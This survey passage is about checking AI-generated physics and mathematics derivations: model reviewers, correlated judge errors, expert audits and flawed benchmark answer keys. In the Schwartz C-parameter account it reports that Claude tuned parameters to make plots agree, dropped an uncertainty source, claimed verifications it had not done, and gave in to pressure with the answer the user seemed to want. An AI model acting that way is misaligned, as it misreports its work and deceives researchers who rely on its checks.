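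An and colleagues tested their system without that help on 18 mathematics research projects, proposed by experts who did not know the solutions. With GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer, the system produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts then accepted.

All 17 proofs the reviewer accepted were correct, but with so few, the true share of bad proofs among those it accepts could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. It also rejected 197 candidates. If nearly all of those were wrong, it rejected all of about 200 wrong proofs, which would put its rate of false acceptance below about 2%. Many candidates were presumably repeated attempts at the same few problems, so the real uncertainty is larger. The count also doesn't show how many of the 197 were correct.

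In their earliest attempts, An and colleagues had also used one model to write and check proofs, in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. They attributed this to using the same model for both tasks. But the system that produced the 17 sound proofs used one model for both too, so a stronger model or the divided review may have helped more than a different reviewer would have.

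Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang (2026) compared two ways of organising agents that solve mathematics problems. In a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors. When agents discussed a shared solution in a looser arrangement, their warnings were less precise, but they reached more correct answers. In the pipeline, the reviewer's criticism was separate advice that the other agents could ignore.

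### Judging work that has no reference answer

Model review would be most useful for open problems, but it is also hardest to evaluate there. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Four models then judged every submission without a reference answer. Each judge had to list what a solution must establish, check the assumptions and decisive steps, and give no credit for a lemma the solver had left out.

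One of the problems concerns Linus Pauling's estimate of residual entropy, the disorder that remains in a crystal such as ice near absolute zero. The task is to determine whether the estimate's error shrinks to zero as each point in a network has more neighbours, regardless of the network's size. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks that are not too large compared with the number of neighbours, and the judge that used the same model rated the proof as partial progress. GPT-6 Astra found a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted it. A numerical test could not have distinguished these results, because both are correct for every network small enough to test.

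The judges often disagreed. The table shows how many of the 82 submissions from each solver each judge counted as solved.

| Solver | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
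| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more solutions from the two GPT models than any other judge did, and fewer from the other models. It may favor its own family, or it may be the best of the four judges, able to follow correct proofs that the others couldn't and to find errors that they missed. The table fits both explanations equally well. The judges disagreed more about whether GLM-5.3 Flash had overstated what it proved. GPT-5.6 Sol found such claims in 25 of GLM-5.3 Flash's submissions, and GLM-5.3 found them in 76.

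All four judges accepted a solution to ten of the problems, and 18 had a solution that at least one judge accepted. Li and colleagues warn that the judges may share errors, so we cannot infer from their agreement how often they are wrong. They recommend that experts check a sample of the solutions, including the unanimous cases, without knowing the verdicts.

Such an expert audit exists for a different test. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. In each task, an agent has to produce numerical results and a paper. A program checks the numbers, and a reviewer agent running GPT-5.6 Sol checks the paper and the agent's working against criteria written by the physicist who made the task. The graders passed 25 of GPT-6 Astra's 168 runs, and physicists then went through all 168.

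The physicists found nine runs that should have passed. Eight had failed because of faults in the task, such as unclear instructions or too tight a tolerance. The reviewer agent wrongly failed the ninth because text-recognition software had dropped the minus sign from an energy that the paper printed correctly. On another task, the reviewer agent marked three papers down for lacking measured curves that the instructions had forbidden downloading, although those runs would have failed anyway. The physicists overturned none of the 25 passes, which is encouraging, but the audit concentrated on explaining failures, so it was a weaker test for false acceptances.

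You et al. also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade an early round of the runs. When the numbers had passed and the reviewer's verdict decided the outcome, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 48 of 53 runs by GPT-6 Astra. On runs by Claude Opus 5.5, the two reviewers agreed on 58 of 67, and only Claude passed the run in eight of the nine disagreements. Overall, Claude passed 44 of its own runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37.

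The same audit gives a good reason to have someone other than the writer check a derivation. The physicists often found that an agent had validated its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the test could not have failed.

### Steps that physicists leave out

Published derivations skip steps that experts find obvious, and a reviewer has to decide whether each gap is harmless. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, tested whether models can fill such gaps. They wrote 12 questions about well-known statements in quantum field theory and string theory and had experts grade the explanations given by ten model configurations. The models' final statements were right 92% to 100% of the time. The share of answers that supplied the usually omitted step ranged from 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

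One problem is to explain why a certain theory in two space dimensions, labelled by a whole number k, can describe a bosonic system only when k is even. GPT-4.1 noted that the theory contains a fermion when k is odd and concluded that it can't be bosonic. It left out the step of showing that this fermion is "transparent", which means that carrying it around any other particle has no effect. A fermion without that property isn't a local particle, so its presence doesn't rule out a bosonic system.

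Reviewing a derivation also requires the ability to supply missing steps, though Yu and colleagues did not test models as reviewers. A reviewer without that ability can't tell a customary omission from a hole in the argument, so it will either miss holes or object to every shortcut. The spread in performance between models also suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal in these fields.

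Pointed questions sometimes helped. One problem presents two common statements about "anomalies" that seem to contradict each other because physicists use the word in two senses. When Yu and colleagues added a hint to check whether both statements used the word in the same sense, Qwen3.5's score rose from 0 to 4 on a five-point scale, but GPT-4.1's fell from 3 to 1.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

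The main objection to model review is that the models may miss the same errors, because they learn from much the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both, but if the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, 6% do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know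 Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for legal questions.

These percentages are not the 60% in the example above. They describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong, and a reviewer needs to know how often both are wrong in the first place. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that for models judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two judges with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

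p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, this comes to 60%, so the example's pessimistic case is close to what Hossain and colleagues observed.

They also convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges, which makes these three equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Acceptance of a derivation by all three is therefore only slightly better evidence than acceptance by one.

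Other data look more favorable to model review. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models decide whether agents' work met specific written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors that either judge made, then with two equally accurate judges, roughly 30% of each judge's errors would also be made by the other, and about 3% of errors in the example would get past both. Judges may be less likely to share a bias when checking a definite requirement than when choosing the better of two answers. None of these studies used physics derivations, so the number for physics could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

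### Making reviewers less alike

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to take the reviewer from a different model family. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found a correlation of 0.67 between the results of models in the same family and 0.53 across families. Hossain and colleagues found no such gap among the strongest judges, with correlations of 0.40 within the Gemini family and 0.42 across companies. The correlation between strong and weak models was only 0.07, partly because weak models make so many mistakes. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of that mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

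One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of Song's planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so here too the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

A different kind of tool provides a more independent check than another language model. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a model reviewer checks whether the solver understood the problem or exploited a loophole, and Lean separately checks that the stated theorem has a valid proof. A model's misconception about algebra can't carry over into Lean's check. Li and colleagues describe a counting problem where Kimi K3 checked its program against a second, brute-force one. The two agreed because both used the same wrong convention. A mathematical identity that didn't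 depend on either program exposed the mistake.

A third reply is to require the reviewer to identify specific faults. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, instructs its reviewer to quote each faulty step and explain what is wrong with it. Readers can then check the complaint without trusting the reviewer. For the rod, a useful review would quote the expression ½mL²(dθ/dt)² and explain that a uniform rod has a third of that kinetic energy, which a one-line integral confirms.

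In *Grading the Unspoken*, Yu and colleagues print GPT-5.2's answer about the bosonic theory as an example of success at supplying the omitted step. The answer labels the theory's particles by whole numbers and states that carrying particle n around particle m multiplies the quantum state by exp(2πi nm/k). It then claims that for odd k the particle (k + 1)/2 is transparent, which would mean this factor equals 1 for every m. The claim is false for k = 3, where carrying particle 2 around particle 1 gives exp(4πi/3), but the experts who graded the answer let it through. A model reviewer that pointed out this step would have given them something to check in a few seconds.

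Requiring reviewers to name specific faults reduces false rejections, because people or programs can dismiss complaints that don't hold up. It does less to catch errors the reviewer missed. *MECA* (2026), a system that proposes mathematical conjectures, also requires evidence when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The reviewer has to pick a concrete case, confirm that it meets the assumptions and calculate the quantity in question. If any of this is missing, a program changes the pass to "audit incomplete". In the pendulum problem, the reviewer would have to choose a rod, say one metre long, and calculate its period for small swings from how its mass is distributed. The result is 1.64 seconds, whereas the derivation's formula gives 2.01 seconds.

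## The view that an expert must make the final check

Programs and proof assistants take some of the physics as given, and an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes about it as the AI that wrote the derivation. Supporters of a final expert check think someone who knows the system has to judge whether that physics is right. In the rod example, the expert would compare the derivation with the problem and question why it includes a string.

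Experts also know much that rarely gets written down, such as which approximations usually fail and what specialists test before they believe a result. The Harvard theorist Andrew Strominger used that kind of knowledge when he tested early versions of ChatGPT. Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the answers sounded clever but did not survive scrutiny.

Another argument is that someone who takes responsibility for a paper has a strong reason to check it first. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbade it on the grounds that a language model can't take responsibility for a paper. He thought this was a good point, and his acknowledgments state that he is fully responsible for the content.

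How much an expert adds depends on what the expert catches that other checks miss. Several physicists have described research they did or checked with AI in enough detail to give some idea of what that is.

### The C-parameter calculation

Schwartz gives the most detailed account. He chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. Under his rules, he could not edit Claude's files or paste in his own calculations.

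The problem concerns the debris that flies out when an electron and a positron collide. The C-parameter describes the shape of that debris with one number, from 0 for two narrow jets flying in opposite directions to 1 for an even spray. Its definition is

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is spread along three perpendicular axes. If only three particles come out, their momenta have to cancel, so they lie in a plane and one of the λs is zero. The other two add up to 1, so their product is at most ¼ and C is at most ¾. The simplest approximation therefore predicts many events just below ¾ and none above it. The next approximation allows a fourth particle but predicts an infinite spike just above ¾. To remove the spike, one has to add up the troublesome terms from every order of approximation, which physicists call resummation.

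In December 2025, no frontier model could write the paper from a single prompt, so Schwartz had Claude, GPT and Gemini draw up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked through the plan, and by the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations looked right, and the plots showed the theory agreeing with a simulation.

Then he read the draft and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. In a plot of the uncertainties, it had dropped one of the standard sources because the effect seemed too large, and then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Comparing a formula with a simulation is normally a good check, but it tests nothing if the writer can change the formula until the two agree.

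The worst error was in the formula that splits the calculation into separate factors for the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on it. Schwartz also missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. He then got it fixed with one short prompt, telling Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it should derive a new factor from first principles.

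Another error is easy to show in a few lines. The draft assumed that a low-energy particle raises C by an amount proportional to its energy, without deriving this. But if the extra particle moves in the same plane as the other three, one λ is still zero and C still can't exceed ¾. What matters is the particle's momentum out of the plane, kₓ. If the particle's total momentum is k and the energy of the collision is Q, the third λ becomes ε = kₓ²/(|k|Q). The other two share what is left, so

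C = 3[¼(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε)] ≈ ¾ + (3/2)ε

Schwartz noticed that the set-up seemed wrong and told Claude to start from scratch. Claude then found that two lines of the draft gave the wrong relation without a derivation, and it derived the dependence on kₓ². GPT solved the integral that followed.

Claude could run the usual cross-checks but didn't know which ones to choose, so choosing them was much of Schwartz's contribution. One check tests that the prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale that the method introduces. Another expands the resummed formula to see whether it reproduces the ordinary approximation. Each check that Schwartz named exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude needed about five minutes for each, where he would have given a student two weeks.

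He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed working. They caught some of its errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. For example, none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, and a stray log(4π) remained. Agreement among the models was a useful sign, but he went through the calculations himself.

An expert's questions can also make the check less reliable. Claude often reported that it had verified a result when it hadn't, so Schwartz had to press it to check again. If he pressed too long on one point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer. An expert who expects the wrong answer could get it confirmed this way.

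### What the expert's check left in

The final paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), still has some slips in the version dated 7 January 2026. It places the three particles in the xz-plane, but the momenta it lists have no x-component, so they lie in the yz-plane.

A more interesting slip is in the proof that C can't exceed ¾ for three particles. The paper writes C as a fraction but maximises only the numerator. The denominator is largest at the same point, so the printed steps don't show that the fraction is largest there too. The bound is still correct, as the argument with the λs shows.

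The paper also defines the factor for the jets by setting a squared mass equal to a squared momentum divided by a momentum. The units don't match, even with ħ = c = 1. Dividing instead by the fraction of the jet's energy that each particle carries makes them match and reproduces the factor of 12 in the paper's formula, so the definition probably uses the wrong symbol.

Three language models and a specialist who went through the calculation all missed these slips. The slips need not affect the final prediction, and papers written entirely by people contain plenty like them, but an automatic units check would have caught the last one. Expert judgement works better in addition to mechanical checks than in place of them.

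We can draw only limited conclusions from this case because Schwartz tells the story himself, on the website of the company that makes Claude, and nobody else has counted the errors. The case is also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a blog post from March, repeats his comparison of Claude to a second-year student who never tires but needs close supervision. By September, a newer Claude had done a larger calculation with almost no supervision.

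### Nine loops, checked by the previous record holder

In August 2025 the science writer Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, wrote on his blog that doing physics by chatting with a model was "a lot less plausible" than writing software that way (4 gravitons, *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, 2025). A year later he challenged AI companies to solve one of the open problems in his old field on a computing budget that an ordinary academic could afford. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so within a month.

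Physicists in this field study scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They approximate an amplitude by adding corrections called loops. Each further loop takes far more work, and most calculations stop at two or three. In a simplified theory called planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, a team led by Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had reached eight loops for six particles in 2023, and the challenge was to reach nine.

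Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), they stated the problem in one sentence, added that they were going to bed, and told Claude to keep working and report every four to six hours. The run took several days.

Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon and his collaborators had developed. It starts with every function that could be the answer, each with an unknown coefficient, and applies physical conditions until only one combination is left. Claude did this directly for the amplitude and also through a simpler quantity, called a form factor, which a symmetry relates to the amplitude. At nine loops, this second route began with 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in memory. Claude used the symmetry to guess part of the answer, which reduced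 the number to 76,000, and the physical conditions then left a single solution. Claude worked in whole numbers throughout, so there were no rounding errors.

The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that the two routes gave more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients and that all of them matched. This agreement makes a random error very unlikely, but both routes relied on the same team's published methods, and the same model wrote both programs.

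Anthropic then asked Dixon to check the result. He received it on 1 September and spent two weeks on it before confirming that it was correct. According to a Chinese-language account by 新智元, he remarked that Claude was checking his team's earlier work while he was checking Claude's. He was well prepared because his group had been training its own, much smaller models to predict amplitudes with more loops, relying on its tools to test any answer a machine proposed.

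Another group came close to the same result. Song He and two colleagues, from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, published core data for the six-particle amplitude from two to nine loops on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They had built the framework themselves and used GPT-6 for some of the conditions. Physicists can compare Claude's data with theirs, which came from different people and a different model.

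Each of Claude's two routes cost between one and two thousand dollars. On the direct route, only about $100 of that paid for running the calculation on 96 processors for a week, and nearly all the rest for the language model. These figures leave out the two weeks of Dixon's time.

In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel discusses how far to trust the story. Anthropic paid him for his article, at roughly the rate he would have earned as a journalist, but he signed no agreement with the company and didn't change his conclusions. He hasn't seen the logs of the run, so there is some doubt about how little help Claude needed, but not about the amplitude, which Dixon checked separately. Since the model is public, he expects other scientists to find out quickly if Anthropic exaggerated.

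He also thinks the problem was easier than it may sound, because several papers had already worked out a clear recipe. In his view, we can learn a lot from the result about what a theorist with a spare $1,000 can do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. The recipe also made the check easier. Unlike Schwartz, Dixon did not have to decide whether the approximation was suitable, because his own team had settled such questions years before.

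### When the expert already knows what to look for

Physicists can judge a model's work most easily when they know what the answer should look like. According to Kagan-Kans, a Turkish physicist reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in ten hours. The original had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Few people could be better placed to check the result, but it was already known.

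Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Francesco Zamponi study jamming, which happens when grains or other particles are packed so tightly that they can no longer move past one another. About ten years ago they found that two exponents in the theory satisfy a + b = 1, but they didn't know why. In 2026 they proved it with help from Claude (Skuse 2026, *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math*; Dumé 2026, *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*). They had chosen the statement long before any AI worked on it, so they didn't have to check whether Claude had proved something easier or built the wrong model of the system. They still had to check that the proof was valid, which a proof assistant could in principle do instead.

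Strominger's own project with ChatGPT, together with Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and others, dealt with collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A gluon's spin can point along its motion or against it, and in a "single-minus" amplitude exactly one gluon's spin direction differs from the rest. Textbooks show that these amplitudes are zero at the simplest level of approximation for ordinary momenta. Anyone who gets a different answer has to identify which assumption of the textbook argument fails, and a specialist will look for that first. The paper includes one difficult calculation that, as Schwartz understands it, an unreleased version of GPT did largely by itself.

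He adds that physicists still chose the direction of every AI-assisted paper he knew of, including a 2025 paper by Stephen Hsu in which AI played a central part. In his view, the models could not tell which problems were interesting. He had the same problem with BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he built with Claude. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that Claude found similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were technically correct but of no great interest to scientists in those fields, so he asked specialists which questions they cared about. Computations, units checks and formal proofs would not have rejected the uninteresting results, because they contained no errors.

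### Written in days, checked in weeks

One objection to this view is that there are too few experts. Dixon spent longer checking the nine-loop amplitude than Claude spent computing it. A specialist working one day a week could check about five results of that size in a year, and an agent could produce that many in a month or two. Schwartz alone runs four or five projects at once.

The physicists who spoke to Kagan-Kans describe an explosion of new papers, and some readers have stopped trying to keep up. In late November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper that proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions, a goal physicists have pursued for most of a century. A day later the physics blog atdotde, in *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), wrote that everybody was talking about the paper but nobody has time to read papers anymore. The blogger skimmed it, put some concerns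 to Claude and concluded that important issues remained open. The blogger included the conversation in the post and asked for readers' comments, which the blogger would value more than Claude's.

Mathematicians have the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written papers. One described a way to multiply very large numbers faster than most experts had thought possible. David Harvey, who helped find the previous best method and is one of the people best qualified to check the new one, responded two weeks later with *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). Harvey found the claim plausible but had not checked most of the details. As Harvey understood it, most of the employees who released the papers didn't understand them either. If so, the papers came out before anyone had made the expert check that this view requires.

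Well-publicised successes give experts more derivations to check. After von Hippel's article appeared, readers began sending him their own claimed breakthroughs. He responded on his blog, 4 gravitons, with a post titled "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong". An expert who applies this rule saves a lot of time and probably reaches the right verdict in most cases, but will also reject a correct derivation from an outsider, because the rule depends only on who sent it.

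One answer from defenders of expert checking is that research can still be much faster than before, even when the checking is slow. Schwartz needed about a week to get the C-parameter results right, but the whole project took only two weeks. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. By those figures, he worked roughly six to eleven times as fast as he would have alone, even though he checked every step. He now uses the time to work on more ambitious problems, where most of his attempts fail, rather than to publish a paper every two weeks.

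Another answer is to let models do the reading and have experts judge what they find. Harvey used long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1 to understand the multiplication algorithm. Andreas Karch, who learned that his own solution to a test problem was subtly wrong, now has GPT-6 Astra go through one of his old papers a day. He told Kagan-Kans that it produces comments on nearly all of them. He can judge those comments quickly because he wrote the papers. For someone else's paper, an expert would have to work out which comments matter, and the audit of astrophysics papers described earlier shows how much time bad comments can waste.

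Dixon's group had tools for testing candidate answers before Claude produced one, which is a better model where the subject allows it. The expert then spends most of their time building tests that work for many results. Brenner's team did something similar with its numerical integral for cosmic strings. This approach helps less with a calculation like Schwartz's, where the main mistake was in the formula that any such test would have started from.

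It is also unclear where future experts will come from. Schwartz was glad to hand Claude the tedious work of running simulations and finding out why they disagree with the theory, but he says this work is one of the main ways graduate students learn. If they no longer do it, fewer of them may develop the judgement that let him see that a formula was wrong. He doesn't claim to know how to replace that training.

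Schwartz doubts that the need for experts will last. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026, he showed a slide that read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not", as Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*. By his rough extrapolation, models will reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. Supervisors can check a second-year student's project because they know how to do it themselves, but they often don't know how to do a good postdoc's work, so they rely more on the postdoc's record and on whether other people can reproduce the result.

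## How often current systems are wrong, and how often the answer key is

All five views on checking assume that many derivations are wrong. The actual share affects how likely a rejected derivation is to be wrong. Suppose a check rejects 90% of wrong derivations and 5% of right ones. If 400 of 1,000 derivations are wrong, the check rejects 360 of those and 30 right ones, so about 92% of the rejected derivations are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, it rejects 18 of those and 49 right ones, and the figure falls to about 27%.

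Until recently, published scores put physics in the first situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of summer 2026, scored 47% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, and 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) doubted these figures because physicists who used the models in their own work reported much better results. The group, mostly at Yale University, had physicists review the questions, reference answers and model responses in six well-known tests.

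### Six tests, marked again

Each case got one of three labels. A case was a model error if the question was sound, the reference answer was right and the model's answer was wrong. It was a grader error if the grader rejected a right answer. The third label was for faults in the test, such as a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a missing assumption. Any case with such a fault got the third label, whatever the model had answered.

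The table shows how many cases got each label and how GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed. Each score is an average over four attempts, except the first CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Test | Faults in the test | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
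| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench (up to olympiad level) | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases, but that total combines two kinds of audit. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the experts examined every question they took on, including ones the model may have answered correctly. For the other four tests, they examined only answers that the grader had rejected. Of those 250 rejected answers, 12 were model errors, or about one in twenty.

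GPT-5.6 Sol still gets between 5% and 21% of attempts wrong by the corrected scores. These are a better guide to its error rate than the audit, which included a question from Humanity's Last Exam or PHYBench only if the model had failed it five times in a row, and single attempts fail more often than that. Weaker models do much worse. On the corrected CritPt problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6% and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, scored 28.2%, both without tools. When someone runs a small model on their own computer, most of the answers the key rejects are still wrong.

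### Wrong keys and wrong graders

A check that takes seconds would have caught some of the faulty reference answers. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, two observers moving relative to each other look at the same four stars. The first sees the same angle between every pair of stars. The second sees stars 1 and 2 at 90 degrees, and star 3 at 135 degrees from both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

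Relativity changes the angles but leaves certain ratios of them alone. One such ratio is

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄)]

For the first observer all the angles are equal, so the ratio is 1, and it must also be 1 for the second. With θ₁₂ = 90° and θ₂₃ = 135°, the requested quantity is 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer, but the reference answer was −√2. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be either, so checking the sign would have revealed the mistake. The Yale reviewer found that the test's own solution had the right algebra but an arithmetic error in the last line.

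Other questions had no single right answer. A PRISM-Physics problem asks how long an electron takes to fly from emission to detection, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds. A CritPt problem asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic model and sets its coupling strengths to 1, but doesn't specify whether they multiply the Pauli matrices or the spin operators, which are half as large. Each term contains two operators, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four.

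A textbook phrase can lead to a wrong answer key, as in a UGPhysics question about a damped spring. Critical damping is the amount of friction that brings the spring to rest fastest without overshooting. The question asks whether a particle with less friction could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner, and the reference answer is no. The model's answer, yes, is correct because a particle with less friction passes through that position, while a critically damped particle released from rest approaches it without ever reaching it.

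Grader errors were the larger problem in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders follow fixed rules. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls of weight P sit on a smooth table with a rope around them, and a fourth identical ball rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, and both are about 0.136P. The grader gave the answer zero because it measures how much editing would turn one formula into the other. A test for symbolic equality or a numerical comparison would have shown that the two formulas are equal.

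Better software still misses some correct answers. For the quantum field theory problems mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues first compared formulas with SymPy, then had Claude Opus 5 reread the answers SymPy had not accepted. SymPy alone accepted 68% of the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol. The rereading raised the score to 100%, so SymPy had missed 24 of 75 correct answers. Three field theorists also read a sample of 60 responses from 15 models, and Claude's verdicts on correctness matched theirs 98% of the time, which is evidence that the jump did not come from lenient judging.

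CritPt is harder to diagnose because its reference answers are secret and its grading service reports only total scores. The Yale auditors solved 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the original wording, scored 82.6% on those problems when graded against the auditors' answers. Even if it had failed the other 14, its overall score would be 66%, twice the official figure. Either the official grader rejects many right answers or many official answers are wrong, and outsiders can't tell which. Ansari and colleagues blame the grading. They note that Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and that its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Both corrections are less independent of the models than is ideal, because Anthropic has an interest in a high score, and only one Yale auditor worked on each problem and could use AI tools.

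### How far to trust the corrected scores

The scores rose for different reasons. In PRISM-Physics, the average number of right answers per attempt rose from 13 out of 100 to about 70 out of 74, mostly because the grader had marked right answers wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, the number of right answers fell slightly, from about 95 before the audit to 91 after, but the score rose because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every question that the auditors removed.

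Removing those questions is fair if they are faulty. Ansari and colleagues add that the model often solved such a question correctly and the reference answer was wrong, so they weren't just discarding its failures. The corrected score depends heavily on how many questions were faulty, and estimates differ. The auditors faulted 86 of 202, or 43%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a separate review of 99 physics questions from the same exam, in which 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. If only 16% of the 202 had been removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's 95 right answers would have given it a score of about 56%.

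Much of the gap is probably due to the Yale label including ambiguous questions, which the 16% figure excludes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* mentions one such question, about metal fatigue, where the answer depends on whether the maximum number of load cycles is taken to be 10⁶ or 10⁷. Both values are standard, so a model that picks the one the answer key doesn't use has made no error in physics. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

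The review process may also have favoured the model. For the four tests in which only rejected answers counted, physics PhD students read the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before they chose a label. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on 71%. Most disagreements were about whether the test or its grader was at fault, and neither label counts as a model error. In 22 cases, only one of the two students blamed the model, and a third reviewer decided. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases (14%), so the main finding still holds.

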